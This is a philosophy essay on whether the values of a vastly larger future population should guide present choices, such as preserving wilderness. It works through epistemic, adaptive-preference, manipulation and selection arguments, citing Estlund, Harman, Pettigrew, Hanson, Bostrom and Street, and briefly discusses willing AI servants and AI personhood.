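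Even a sign of expertise that everyone accepts may not justify giving a group's opinion extra weight. Mill proposed extra votes for educated citizens. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, grants that education helps people to rule wisely, but points out that the educated might also be more racist than others, which could cancel the benefit. The same objection applies to giving later generations extra weight because they know more history. They might know everything we know and more, but if they all made their living from construction, their opinion about the forest might still be worse than ours.

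The economist Bryan Caplan was unconvinced, arguing in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since it would be natural to obey the group with better judgement over the larger one if we had to choose. But Estlund holds that a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that is better than random and that people with very different opinions can accept, not because one side has more people. Similarly, a properly conducted jury trial gives the jailer a duty to hold a convicted defendant, even if the jury made a mistake.

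This account could give the descendants authority over decisions they make together once they exist, but not over ours. They have not heard the evidence about the wilderness, argued about it or voted.

### If there is no correct answer

The epistemic argument assumes that one of the two futures is better. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of a correct alternative the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. The correct answer must also be independent of the vote. If a built-over continent were good because most people who ever live favour it, the majority would be right by definition, and its reliability would need no explanation. So the argument can show at most that the descendants are good at recognising a standard that is independent of what they think, not that their values are the standard.

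The epistemic argument doesn't require moral facts entirely independent of human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard of correctness could be one that a society has constructed, as long as it did so before making the decision. But our descendants may construct a different standard from ours. Their verdict would then be good evidence about their standard, and we would need a further argument to show that it is any evidence about ours.

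For people who reject objective moral truth, the strength of this argument depends on what they put in its place. Karnofsky, for example, calls himself a "moral quasi-realist", though philosophers usually give the term a different meaning. He thinks morality is not objective but still cares greatly what he would think if he had learned more and reflected for longer. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective even though he would like to improve his own. Someone with this view can treat the descendants' opinions as evidence of where further thought would lead, but only if the descendants started from concerns like ours and thought about them in ways we would respect. One thoughtful descendant who loved forests as a child and changed her mind after years of study would be better evidence than a trillion who never cared about forests.

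Karnofsky contrasts this position with that of a "moral super-anti-realist", who thinks that morality is strictly subjective and that there is nothing interesting to say about how to improve it. For such a person, the descendants' approval of the city is just another fact about what people like. The descendants could still teach this person about the city's consequences, for example that a built-over continent floods every spring, but a report from one competent engineer would be enough for that.

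## Values formed by the choice they are asked to judge

Our choices can affect what future people value even when they don't affect which people will exist. Suppose the same 8 trillion descendants will live whatever we do, and we are choosing how to educate the next few generations. Under policy P, children spend a month of every year in the forest, where they track animals and read poems about rivers. Under policy Q, they spend the month designing streets and learning the history of great cities. Either tradition, once started, keeps going. If we choose P, 6 trillion descendants will love wilderness, and if we choose Q, 6 trillion will love cities. In either case, that majority will think we chose well.

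If someone advises us to do whatever the future majority will endorse, we can follow that advice by choosing either P or Q, because each policy would produce a majority that favours it. Either majority would outnumber the living by 750 to one, but the two would be equally large, so their size can't help us choose.

### When the advice is useful

The advice is not always empty. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses decisions that change the decider's values. Using terms from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, he calls a decision self-reinforcing if you come to think that whatever you chose was best, and self-frustrating if you come to think it was worst. One of his characters, Cheragh, faces a self-frustrating decision about whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until her own book falls short of them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered.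 If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had.

The education policies might lead people to favour what they are taught or turn them against it. A compulsory month of camping every year, for example, might put most people off forests for life. Possibly, most people would reach the same opinion whichever education they had.

| Type of case | Majority view if we choose P | Majority view if we choose Q | What the advice permits |
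|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | P was better | Q was better | Either policy |
| Self-frustrating | Q was better | P was better | Neither policy |
| Same view either way | P was better | P was better | P |

The advice picks out one policy only in the last row, where the majority's opinion doesn't depend on what we do.

The size and enthusiasm of the majorities are poor guides for breaking the tie in the first row. If Q would win the support of 7 trillion people and P that of only 6 trillion, the difference may only mean that Q would be taught more thoroughly. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) shows the problem with enthusiasm through the case of Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, and Mary knows she shouldn't have one. If she has one anyway, she will love the child and find the thought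 of its not existing unbearable. She would therefore be much gladder about that choice than about the better one, which would leave her only mildly glad to have been sensible.

### Being glad and being right

Harman asks why expecting to be glad of a choice is sometimes a good reason to make it and sometimes isn't. She was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, and realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day. That seems a good reason to work. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby might also know that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but this seems a bad reason to conceive at fourteen.

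The two arguments appear to share a principle, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer it and that you won't then be in a worse position to judge. Harman rejects this principle. The young mother's later preference is reasonable because it comes from her love for a particular child, and she can hold it while admitting that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason for the preference.

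The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, so reasoning from her future gladness would tell her both to conceive now and to wait. This shows that the reasoning is flawed, but Harman thinks it misses part of the mistake. Conceiving at fourteen is unreasonable even if she would be glad either way, though people often say of such cases that you can't go wrong. Likewise, the approval of both majorities doesn't show that P and Q are equally good, because one of them could be a serious mistake that nobody who grew up under it would regret.

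Harman still thinks that foreseen gladness is usually some evidence that a choice is right. It stops being evidence if the gladness would be unreasonable or would come from misleading information, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. At least the last of these probably applies to our descendants. A woman who has spent her life designing bridges may be unable to imagine herself as a contented forester, so she may be glad of policy Q without having compared the two lives.

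Her gladness about Q also differs from gratitude for existing, because the same people live under either policy and none of them owes their existence to our choice. A man whose grandparents met as refugees can be glad to be alive and still think nobody should have started the war they fled. But in real life the two feelings are easily confused. If a future pollster asked people whether they were glad their ancestors built the cities, some would say yes because they could not have been born otherwise. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) discusses a similar worry about asking parents whether to have children, since their answers may reflect their gladness that their own children exist.

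Harman's argument is about preferences, and a defender could reply that values are more like beliefs. She allows that a parallel principle might hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't depend on whom we love. If we knew that a better-informed person would come to believe that cities are better than forests, perhaps we should believe it already. This version of the epistemic argument works only if the later belief depends on the facts. Suppose that people educated under Q have a 95% chance of approving of Q whether or not cities really are better. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so their approval shouldn't change our opinion. If the chance were 95% when cities are better and 90% when they aren't, the ratio would be about 1.06, and their approval would be very weak evidence that cities are better.

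Caspar Hare suggested to Harman a simpler diagnosis, that a fact which depends on your doing something can't justify your doing it. This explains why the approval of Q's majority is not a reason to choose Q. Harman doubts that it explains every case. If some experiences make it reasonable to wish you had acted differently even though you acted rightly, a person could regret the right choice if she made it and be glad if she hadn't. She would favour the wrong option whatever she chose, so her preference would mislead her without depending on her choice. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist. If they do, even the agreement in the last row of the table is not conclusive.

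### Weighing selves and weighing generations

Philosophers first noticed many of these difficulties in theories that tell us to satisfy people's wants. In a note to *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry recalls a film in which a failed songwriter makes a pact with the Devil to become a success. The Devil puts him into the body of a famous rock star, while somebody else takes over his old life, living in his house with his wife. The songwriter complains that this isn't what he bargained for, and Barry fully agrees. The songwriter wanted his own life to stay the same, except that his songs would be hits.

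Robert Goodin replied to Barry in *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991). He finds it unattractive to maximise the satisfaction of wants without regard to the people who have them. Wants belong to particular people, and what should matter is how those people's lives go. This is a good reason not to create wants merely to satisfy them, but it doesn't settle the choice of education. The 8 trillion will exist and want things under both policies, and nobody will override an earlier wish of theirs the way the Devil overrode the songwriter's. Bykvist's *Preference Formation and Intergenerational Justice* (2009) brought the formation of preferences into the debate about what generations owe each other. His earlier work on prudence includes a self-frustrating case about marriage, in which a person will wish they hadn't married if they do, and wish they had if they stay single.

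Pettigrew's theory does give an answer in self-reinforcing cases. He treats a person as something like a corporation made up of past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who decides for all of them and then hands the job to the next self. Each option's score is a weighted average of how highly the different selves would rate the outcome if the person chose it.

To apply this to generations, suppose the living all rate policy P at 40 and policy Q at 70. Descendants educated under P would all rate P at 80 and Q at 20, while those educated under Q would all rate P at 10 and Q at 60. Each group of descendants would prefer the policy it was educated under. Rather than compare the policies by either group's ratings alone, Pettigrew thinks we should compare the 80 that P would receive from descendants educated under P with the 60 that Q would receive from those educated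 under Q, after adding the rating the living give each policy.

| Weighting | Score for P | Score for Q | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living and descendants count equally as groups | 60 | 65 | Q |
| Every person counts equally (1,000 to 1) | about 80 | about 60 | P |

The result depends on the weights, so the theory doesn't settle how much say the greater number should have. Following it can also mean choosing an option that everyone would rank second. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate ice cream. You would prefer chocolate after either pill, but you should obviously choose the first menu, because you would enjoy what you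 get much more. Judging by enjoyment is sensible for desserts, and perhaps for interests in general, but it doesn't make the descendants' values the standard. By that measure, a policy that made people as easy to please as the fourteen-star minds would score very well.

The comparison between selves and generations also fails. Pettigrew suggests that we give more weight to selves who share our memories, beliefs and values. This may be acceptable when planning one's own life. Between generations, it would give our descendants more influence the more they agreed with us, and we could increase their influence by teaching them to agree. People living 50,000 years from now would share few of our memories or beliefs and might have almost no weight, however many of them there were. Pettigrew also gives weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit us now. This could give our ancestors weight, but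 not our remote descendants, who cannot make sacrifices for us.

Even if we could agree on the weights, choosing for our descendants would differ from choosing for our future selves. A person who gives up evenings to learn the piano will later be the one who can play, but when a generation decides for its successors, different people bear the burdens and receive the benefits. People also have a special right to run their own lives, even badly, but coming first does not give us that right over our descendants' lives.

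### Learning to like what is left

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the story, and philosophers call preferences like the fox's adaptive. According to *Future Generations and Concepts of Well-Being*, Amartya Sen defines this adaptation as an unconscious change in preferences in the light of the available options. The fox changed his opinion because he couldn't reach the grapes, so his opinion isn't evidence of how they taste.

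Future people could adapt in the same way to whatever we leave them. In a passage that Clark (2020) quotes, Barry imagines people who are happy to walk on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing. He thinks we would have to believe that "something horrible would have happened" to people who did not miss the real things. If all that matters is whether people get what they want, it is hard to explain what is wrong with such a world.

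A generation could use up the forests and also teach its children not to want any. Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, concludes that theories of justice that make people's welfare depend on their own attitudes permit, and even require, one generation to instil "cheap preferences" in the next, meaning preferences that take few resources to satisfy. She defends this education against the objection that it violates the children's autonomy, arguing that schools can encourage modest tastes while also teaching children to think for themselves, though a generation that can revise its preferences also needs the means to act on the revised ones. A child who learns to enjoy walking instead of motor racing has lost nothing important if the racetrack is still there when she grows up, but a child who learns to enjoy plastic trees can't act on a change of mind if the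 last forest has gone.

Calling a preference adaptive can also be a way of dismissing people who know their own lives well. Some philosophers regard a deaf person's preference for being deaf as sour grapes, a view Elizabeth Barnes criticised in 2009. Harman also declines to call the preference misguided, since people can reasonably value the characters they have, but she denies that it shows parents should refuse a cochlear implant for a deaf baby. She thinks they should accept one, though she acknowledges that this is controversial. Pettigrew rejects her account of the disability rights literature. Their dispute is a reason for some caution about dismissing our descendants' love of cities. Our descendants could be reasonably attached to the life they know, and right that it is good, but neither would justify our having chosen it for them.

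### Power over successors

In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis (1944) thought that writers on social questions tended to forget about time. He wrote that we should picture the human race extended from its first appearance to its extinction. In his account, each generation has power over later generations and limits the power of earlier ones by changing the environment it inherits and rebelling against tradition. He argued that the long-term exercise of power, especially in breeding, must mean the power of earlier generations over later ones. In another passage on the website Lewisiana, he adds that generations closer to the extinction of the species will have less of this power.

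On this view, a longer future gives early generations influence over more people. If policy Q shapes the values of 8 trillion people, their number is a measure of the power we have exercised, and it would be odd to treat it as their permission. But Lewis's point about rebellion means that this power is incomplete. People who grew up under Q may abandon cities after three centuries, as many societies have abandoned the religions of their founders.

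The power would be much greater if we could design minds from scratch. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers AI systems that matter morally, are about as intelligent as humans, and want only to serve us. They enjoy serving, nobody forces them to, and they could leave at any time, though they never will. Bales argues that creating such beings would impair their autonomy, or self-government, and that this gives us a strong but not always decisive reason not to create them. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues instead that it could be permissible to design robots that want to serve.

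Bales opens with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which nurses show flowers to babies of the servile Delta caste and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up hating nature and stay in the factories. An adult Delta who votes to build over a forest is expressing a real preference. If the planners wanted the forest gone, though, a billion such votes would be evidence only that the shocks had worked.

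Bales argues that willing servants may have a complaint even though they would not otherwise have existed, because we can wrong people without making them worse off. For example, we would wrong a woman by secretly changing her restaurant order to something healthier. He also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life at all. The servants' contentment still matters, since it is good for them to be happy. But it doesn't show that serving us is a good way to live, because they would have been equally content with any job their designers had chosen.

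### Our values have a history too

A powerful reply to all of this is that other people formed our values too. Most of the 8 billion who want to keep the wilderness didn't work out its worth for themselves. Their parents took them walking, their teachers showed them films about wolves, and some of them visited national parks founded long before they were born. If being shaped by earlier people's choices discredits our descendants' love of cities, it also discredits our love of forests.

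Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, make the same point about training and upbringing. They ask whether an AI system without feelings could be a person in John Rawls's political sense, which requires among other things the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. One objection is that developers give such a system its values in training, so it isn't the author of them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that education and culture also limit which ways of life seem attractive or even intelligible to human beings. We don't conclude that human beings lack the capacity, presumably because people can revise their outlook, if sometimes with great effort. They see no reason to think that artificial systems would be less able to do so, and suggest that such systems might generally find it easier. (They don't believe that current systems have the capacity.)

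The comparison is partly fair. If an external origin were enough to disqualify a value, nobody's values would count. Bales agrees, and doubts that people would be any less autonomous if a creator god had designed them. But being easy to change is different from being able to change oneself. If a developer can quickly reverse a system's values, this shows the developer's power over the system. To show that the system has the capacity Rawls had in mind, we would want to see it change its values for reasons it could explain, including when its developers would prefer that it didn't.

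The reply also doesn't solve the problem with P and Q. The objection is that we can't justify Q by the approval Q would create, which doesn't imply that approval is worthless because somebody taught it. It applies only to the choice that would produce the approval. When Yellowstone became a national park in 1872, its supporters could not have justified the decision by predicting that people who grew up visiting parks would be grateful for them, because people who grew up without parks might have been just as pleased with the ranches and hotels. This doesn't discredit our gratitude now, and we can still draw on our love of wilderness when we decide about a different forest. Similarly, people who grow up under Q can draw on their love of cities in their own decisions, even though that love can't be our reason for choosing Q.

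### Telling education from manipulation

Some ways of forming values are still worse than others. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whom Bales discusses, describes two university colleagues. Ann works hard because that is the kind of person she has become. Beth is more relaxed, until the dean has her hypnotised into a psychological twin of Ann. They then have much the same values, but only Ann's seem to be fully her own. So we can't always tell from the values alone whether they are a person's own.

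According to Mele's account of created minds, a desire is suspect if its owner is practically unable to shed it. Human beings may be unable to shed a desire for food and warmth, but they can question and lose many others. Bales's servants have only one basic desire and nothing that could lead them to give it up. Bales prefers to judge desires by whether the people who shaped them respected the owner's agency. A parent who takes her son to the forest because she thinks it will enrich his life passes this test, but a timber company fails it if it teaches children to fear forests so that it can cut down the trees without protest.

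The two tests can give different results. A loving community might raise its children so thoroughly in its religion that they could never leave it, and a cynical company might implant a taste that people easily outgrow. Mele's test seems more useful for deciding how much to trust someone's opinion, since it concerns whether the person could still revise that opinion in response to reasons. Bales's test is better suited to judging the people who shaped the opinion.

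Another proposal is to ask whether people would keep their values after learning where those values came from. Suppose archivists in the year 5000 publish our records of how we chose policy Q. If the city lovers read them, think them over and still love cities, their values seem to be their own in a way that Beth's are not. The Deltas might well be horrified to learn about the shocks. Some inherited values can pass this test, and we can apply it to our own by reading the history of our schools and parks.

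By itself, the test is too easy to pass. A willing servant could read its own design documents and be delighted by them. People also reflect using what they learned as children, so if their indoctrination were successful enough, they would keep its values even after discovering it. The test needs further conditions, such as freedom to criticise the tradition, some contact with people who live differently, and, as Zwarthoed's argument suggests, the means to live differently after a change of mind. For the people of the year 5000, those means would include a forest to visit. No society, including ours, fully meets these conditions, so the result will be a matter of degree.

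Even if policies P and Q both give people a sound upbringing, the people raised under them may disagree about which is better. Imagine that under each policy people learn their history, argue freely and travel, and that 6 trillion of them, a majority, still endorse the policy they grew up with. Neither majority has been manipulated, and their endorsements still don't help us choose between the policies. A sound upbringing makes people's values their own, but it doesn't ensure that two groups will agree.

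People who change their minds would be better evidence. Suppose 1,000 adults who grew up under Q spend ten years in the forest and 300 of them come to prefer it, while only 20 of 1,000 forest lovers who spend ten years in a city come to prefer the city. The results from these 2,000 people would be some evidence for P, provided that the converts could explain what they had learned and hadn't merely formed a habit, as the addict does in Parfit's story of the daily injections.

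## Values that become common because their holders multiply

A value can become common without anyone planning it and without any adult changing their mind. If city lovers have more children than forest lovers, and most children take after their parents, city lovers will eventually be the majority. This process is called selection. A future majority might owe its size to selection, in which case that size might be better evidence of past birth rates than of whether cities are better than forests.

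### How a minority becomes a majority

Selection needs three things. People must differ in what they value. Their children, or their copies if they are digital minds, must tend to share their values. And people with some values must have more children, make more copies or settle more territory than people with other values.

Suppose 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive, or one in a thousand, would rather build over the wilderness, and their number doubles every 20 years. Everyone else loves the wilderness and has just enough children to replace themselves. All children share their parents' view, and nobody later changes their mind.

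| Years from now | Builders | Forest lovers | Builders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 million | 7.992 billion | 0.1% |
| 100 | 256 million | 7.992 billion | 3% |
| 200 | 8.2 billion | 7.992 billion | 51% |
| 300 | 262 billion | 7.992 billion | 97% |
| 400 | 8.4 trillion | 7.992 billion | 99.9% |

For the first century, the builders would look like a small sect. After ten doublings, or 200 years, there are 1,024 times as many builders as at the start, and they slightly outnumber everyone else. After another 200 years, they outnumber the forest lovers by about a thousand to one, as in the original wilderness case.

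*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that no population can reproduce exponentially forever, because each being takes up space. But a limit on the total population doesn't stop selection. If there were only ever room for 8 billion people, and the builders still doubled relative to the forest lovers every 20 years, both groups would have the same shares as in the table, but the number of forest lovers would shrink instead of holding steady.

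The love of cities need not cause the large families. The builders' religion might forbid contraception and also happen to praise fine buildings. Similarly, the economist Robin Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that the colour purple won't necessarily last just because your actions are making it more popular. It will decline again if the other habits and traits that led you to promote it reproduce more slowly than their rivals. So a value's success may depend mostly on the habits and traits that accompany it.

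### A community that doubles

The Amish, Christian communities who travel by horse and buggy, are a real example of fast growth. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, about 10,245 more than a year earlier and 32% more than in 2017. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. A few outsiders convert, but almost all the growth comes from the communities' own children.

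With five children per couple and 85% staying, each couple has 4.25 children who remain Amish, so the community slightly more than doubles each generation. If 40% stayed, only two would remain per couple, and the community would stop growing. These calculations ignore early deaths and people who never marry. A group with large families can fail to spread its values if enough of its children leave.

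Elizabethtown College reports that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, the Amish would number 8 billion, about the current world population, in a little under 300 years. Growth in the past year was slower, about 2.5%, and at that rate reaching 8 billion would take about 400 years.

In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, Hanson expects world population to fall and then most likely recover through "Amish-like insular fertile cultures", unless human-level AI or an end to ageing comes first. He compares these cultures to the early Christians, who he says outbred the rest of the Roman Empire. He thinks insularity matters most, because a group that mixes with the wider world tends to adopt its small families. He suggests that we work out which of our achievements such people would honestly want to keep, and make those easy for them to use. In a post that Econlib quotes,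 he predicts that our descendants' morality will probably become more like that of traditional farmers.

One of Hanson's readers objects that the United States doesn't have room for 300 million Amish in small farming settlements. They would have to have fewer children or move to cities, where they would meet the mainstream culture and probably have fewer children too. This is a good reason to doubt that any group will double every 20 years for three centuries. But a group with a much smaller growth advantage could still become the majority over the 73,000 years of the wilderness case.

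### What competition might favour

People can multiply by founding colonies as well as by having bigger families. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models selection among people spreading through space. In the model, colonists settle at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds", craft that can start new colonies elsewhere. If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, the colony founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average.

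Suppose *N*/*A* is 2 for the colonists at the front of the expansion. They could leave each star a little sooner, or fly a little farther each time, and still not die out. If some of them do, they pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until *N*/*A* at the front has fallen to 1 and the colonists there are advancing as fast as they can sustain. The model assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that they can act on those values independently, and that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled stars.

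Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes colonists at the front who spend almost nothing on luxuries, because those who spent more have fallen behind. He thinks they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives, and he gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants. Neither side in the wilderness dispute would do well at this frontier, because a colony would launch fewer seeds whether it kept a continent as forest or covered it with fine buildings.

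Hanson makes a more general prediction in *On Evolved Values*, where he argues that with enough further selection, our descendants will know that what they value is simply having more descendants. He partly withdrew this in *More On Evolved Values*. There he suggests that the conscious mind works like a press secretary who manages a person's image, so descendants might want to multiply while sincerely professing something more attractive. If he is right, asking them what they value might not reveal what selection had favoured.

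*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways in which a population could flourish while losing what we value. Both involve "uploads", human minds transferred to computers, which can copy themselves almost instantly. In the first, uploads hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make their personal decisions. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, so their rivals outcompete them. The result may eventually be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but those who spend time on love, jokes or music lose out to those who do only repetitive work.

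Bostrom doesn't claim that either will happen. He is arguing against the optimistic view that because evolution has so far produced minds, science and prosperity, it will continue in good directions. He replies that much of this may have been luck, and that only the lucky planets have observers. Even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the trend could still change direction.

He also distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. The people who enjoy life might run out of resources and die out, or their numbers might hold steady while their share of the population keeps shrinking. The second happens to the forest lovers in the table, whose number stays at 7.992 billion. Their share shrinks even though they never lose an argument.

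### When selection is weak

These forecasts depend on competition that people might be able to stop. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi identifies three things that could each prevent it: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. With a strong enough defence, a group can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands could do this until farmers learned to cross the ocean.

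If competition is bound to prevail without any of these three conditions, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three are missing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 70% chance of no strong defence if both are missing. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. These numbers are only illustrative, but dismissing the possibility requires great confidence about at least one of the conditions.

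Bostrom thinks that only a "singleton" could control selection. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic government or a very stable shared moral code. A smaller power that taxed mindless efficiency and subsidised enjoyable lives would fall behind its rivals. Hanson doubts that government would end selection. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people good at winning its approval. And if it did manage to favour the kinds of people it liked, they would owe their eventual majority to that policy, much as the city lovers under policy Q owed theirs to their schooling.

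Digital minds could check every copy of their values against the original, but this would only stop new values from appearing by accident. If one mind in a thousand already wants to fill the world with copies of itself, accurate copying preserves that wish too, and those minds will become the majority. Bostrom adds that minds also change as they learn, grow and combine with others, and that preventing this might require a "fossilized" society that allowed no experiments.

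Selection also has little effect on values that don't slow anyone down. Assadi mentions a strategy in which people compete as hard as everyone else until they are safe from rivals, and only then start living as they really want. Two fleets of colonists could behave identically for a billion years, even if one intended to plant forests at the end and the other to build cities. If carrying the instructions for that last stage slowed a fleet by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. The strategy requires colonists to be very patient and keep their original aims throughout. If they do, the values of the future majority will depend mainly on who set out.

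Selection is also weaker now because, as Assadi points out, technology changes so quickly that habits useful at one stage have little time to spread before the next. This may explain why many unhelpful practices survive today, but they would have less protection from selection if technology eventually stopped improving.

### What the numbers are evidence of

Nobody knows how strong selection will be, but the reply to the argument from numbers doesn't require a forecast. It applies to any majority that grew in this way:

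1. Selection makes a value more common if the people who hold it multiply faster than others and pass it on.
2. How fast they multiply doesn't depend on whether the value is correct.
3. We should therefore expect the same growth in numbers whether or not the value is correct.
4. So numbers gained in this way are no evidence that the value is correct, and they give it no more authority as a guide to what is good.

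The builders in the table reach 8.4 trillion whether or not cities are better than forests. They all inherited their view from the same 8 million people, so they are also far from independent judges. Their number shows only that their love of cities helped them multiply, or went along with something else that did.

*Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) calls a weapon "symmetric" if it works as well for the bad side as for the good. Violence is symmetric, because being right doesn't make anyone better at fighting. Having large families is symmetric too. Argument should favor the side that is right, because it should be easier to find a sound argument for a true conclusion than for a false one. If the builders' view had spread through persuasion, its growth would therefore have been some evidence for it.

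The spread of farming shows that the number of people who live a certain way can be poor evidence that it is a better way to live. In Assadi's account, farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change.

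Bostrom uses the example of a plague that kills every mammal to argue that the fittest do not necessarily deserve to inherit the world. The germs would have proved fitter than we were, but that outcome would not be a good thing.

An opinion's origin doesn't show that it is false, so the argument leaves the builders' view as well supported as it was when only 8 million people held it. If those people had a good reason to prefer cities, their descendants still have it.

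A defender could also point out that children have some choice about whether to keep their parents' values. Young Amish adults decide whether to join the church, and 85% of them do. That is some evidence that the life suits people who grew up in it, but weaker evidence that it is better than other lives, since few outsiders choose it. In any case, the evidence is the percentage who join, which would be as informative in a community of 10,000 as in one of 10 billion.

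### Cooperation and true belief

Step 2 is the most doubtful premise. Selection might favour correct values, either because groups whose members treat each other well do better or because people who see the truth do better. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure* treats morality itself as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation. A society whose members kept their promises and shared food in a famine would probably outgrow one whose members stole from each other.

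This is plausible, but selection favours whatever kinds of cooperation help a group multiply, and some of them are ugly. A group might share everything among its members and enslave its neighbours. Bostrom's unconscious programs would cooperate very well, since they would follow common standards that let them work together.

The case that selection favours true beliefs is strongest for ordinary facts. Someone who thinks that a deep river is shallow may drown before having children. But *On Evolved Values* describes selection as favouring accurate beliefs combined with a desire for many descendants. On that account, our descendants should be good at predicting whether a built-over continent will flood, because mistakes about floods would leave them with fewer descendants. A mistaken belief that fine buildings are nobler than forests might not reduce their number of descendants, and might even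 increase it by encouraging them to settle more land.

Some philosophers think that selection could also have made us sensitive to moral truths. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) quotes Parfit's suggestion that human beings may owe their success to an ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs owe theirs to speed. Street calls this the tracking account, and prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. On her account, the thought that we should help those who help us survived because it made our ancestors return favours, which got them more help. On this view, the thought worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, and it would have worked just as well if there were no moral truth for it to match.

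Street argues that her explanation is simpler, clearer and more informative. It needs no independent moral truths, and it explains why people care more about their own children than about strangers. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) replies that the three main objections to tracking are flawed and that the idea is less implausible than most people have assumed.

If Artiga is right that correct values tend to help people multiply, the builders' success would be some evidence for their view. But the evidence would be their growth rate, which we could have measured when they were one person in a thousand. If they double every 20 years throughout, the 8.4 trillion builders at the end provide little more evidence than the 8 million did at the start. The evidence would also be weak if something else affected growth more than moral insight did, as a ban on contraception easily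 could.

### Selection shaped our values too

The forest lovers can't simply dismiss the builders as products of selection, because selection shaped the forest lovers too. Most people think that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Street thinks evolution explains why we hold these views and not their opposites. Creatures who took an act's danger as a reason to do it would have done things like walk off cliffs, and so left fewer descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill other men's children.

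Street thinks natural selection has influenced our moral judgements mostly indirectly. It shaped basic tendencies, such as the urge to protect one's young, and culture and reflection built complete moral judgements on these. She also stresses that the evolutionary story is partly speculative.

Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. Realists must say whether selection's influence on our values had anything to do with these truths. If it didn't, our values could match the truth only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda by drifting with the wind and tide. If selection did lead us towards the truth, realists need the tracking account, which she considers the worse scientific explanation.

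One response is that people can change their values by reflecting on them, and over thousands of years we have rejected many. Street agrees that reflection has changed us a great deal, but she points out that we can only test some values against others. If evolution distorted all of them from the start, the values we use to test the others are distorted too.

If love of forests and love of cities both grew out of tendencies that had nothing to do with the truth, neither side can claim to be reliable, and having more members doesn't help the larger side. Similarly, if a thousand boats drift onto one beach and a single boat drifts onto another, the currents explain the difference, and we have no reason to think that the crowded beach is where the boats were meant to go.

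Realists have ways to resist the dilemma. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that their response depends on whether a particular normative claim is true. If it is, realists can accept that selection and moral truth are unrelated. If it is false, they can accept that the two are related. Either way, he concludes, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. If he or Artiga is right, both sides may have some moral knowledge, and we would have to examine each side's reasons to find out who is right about the wilderness.

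Street's own solution is to give up realism. She describes one view on which what a person has reason to do depends on what they would judge after bringing all their judgements into balance. On this view, selection shaped the judgements we start from but didn't lead us away from any independent truth. Each group's reasons would depend on its own values, so another trillion builders would make no difference to our reasons unless we already cared about how many people agreed.

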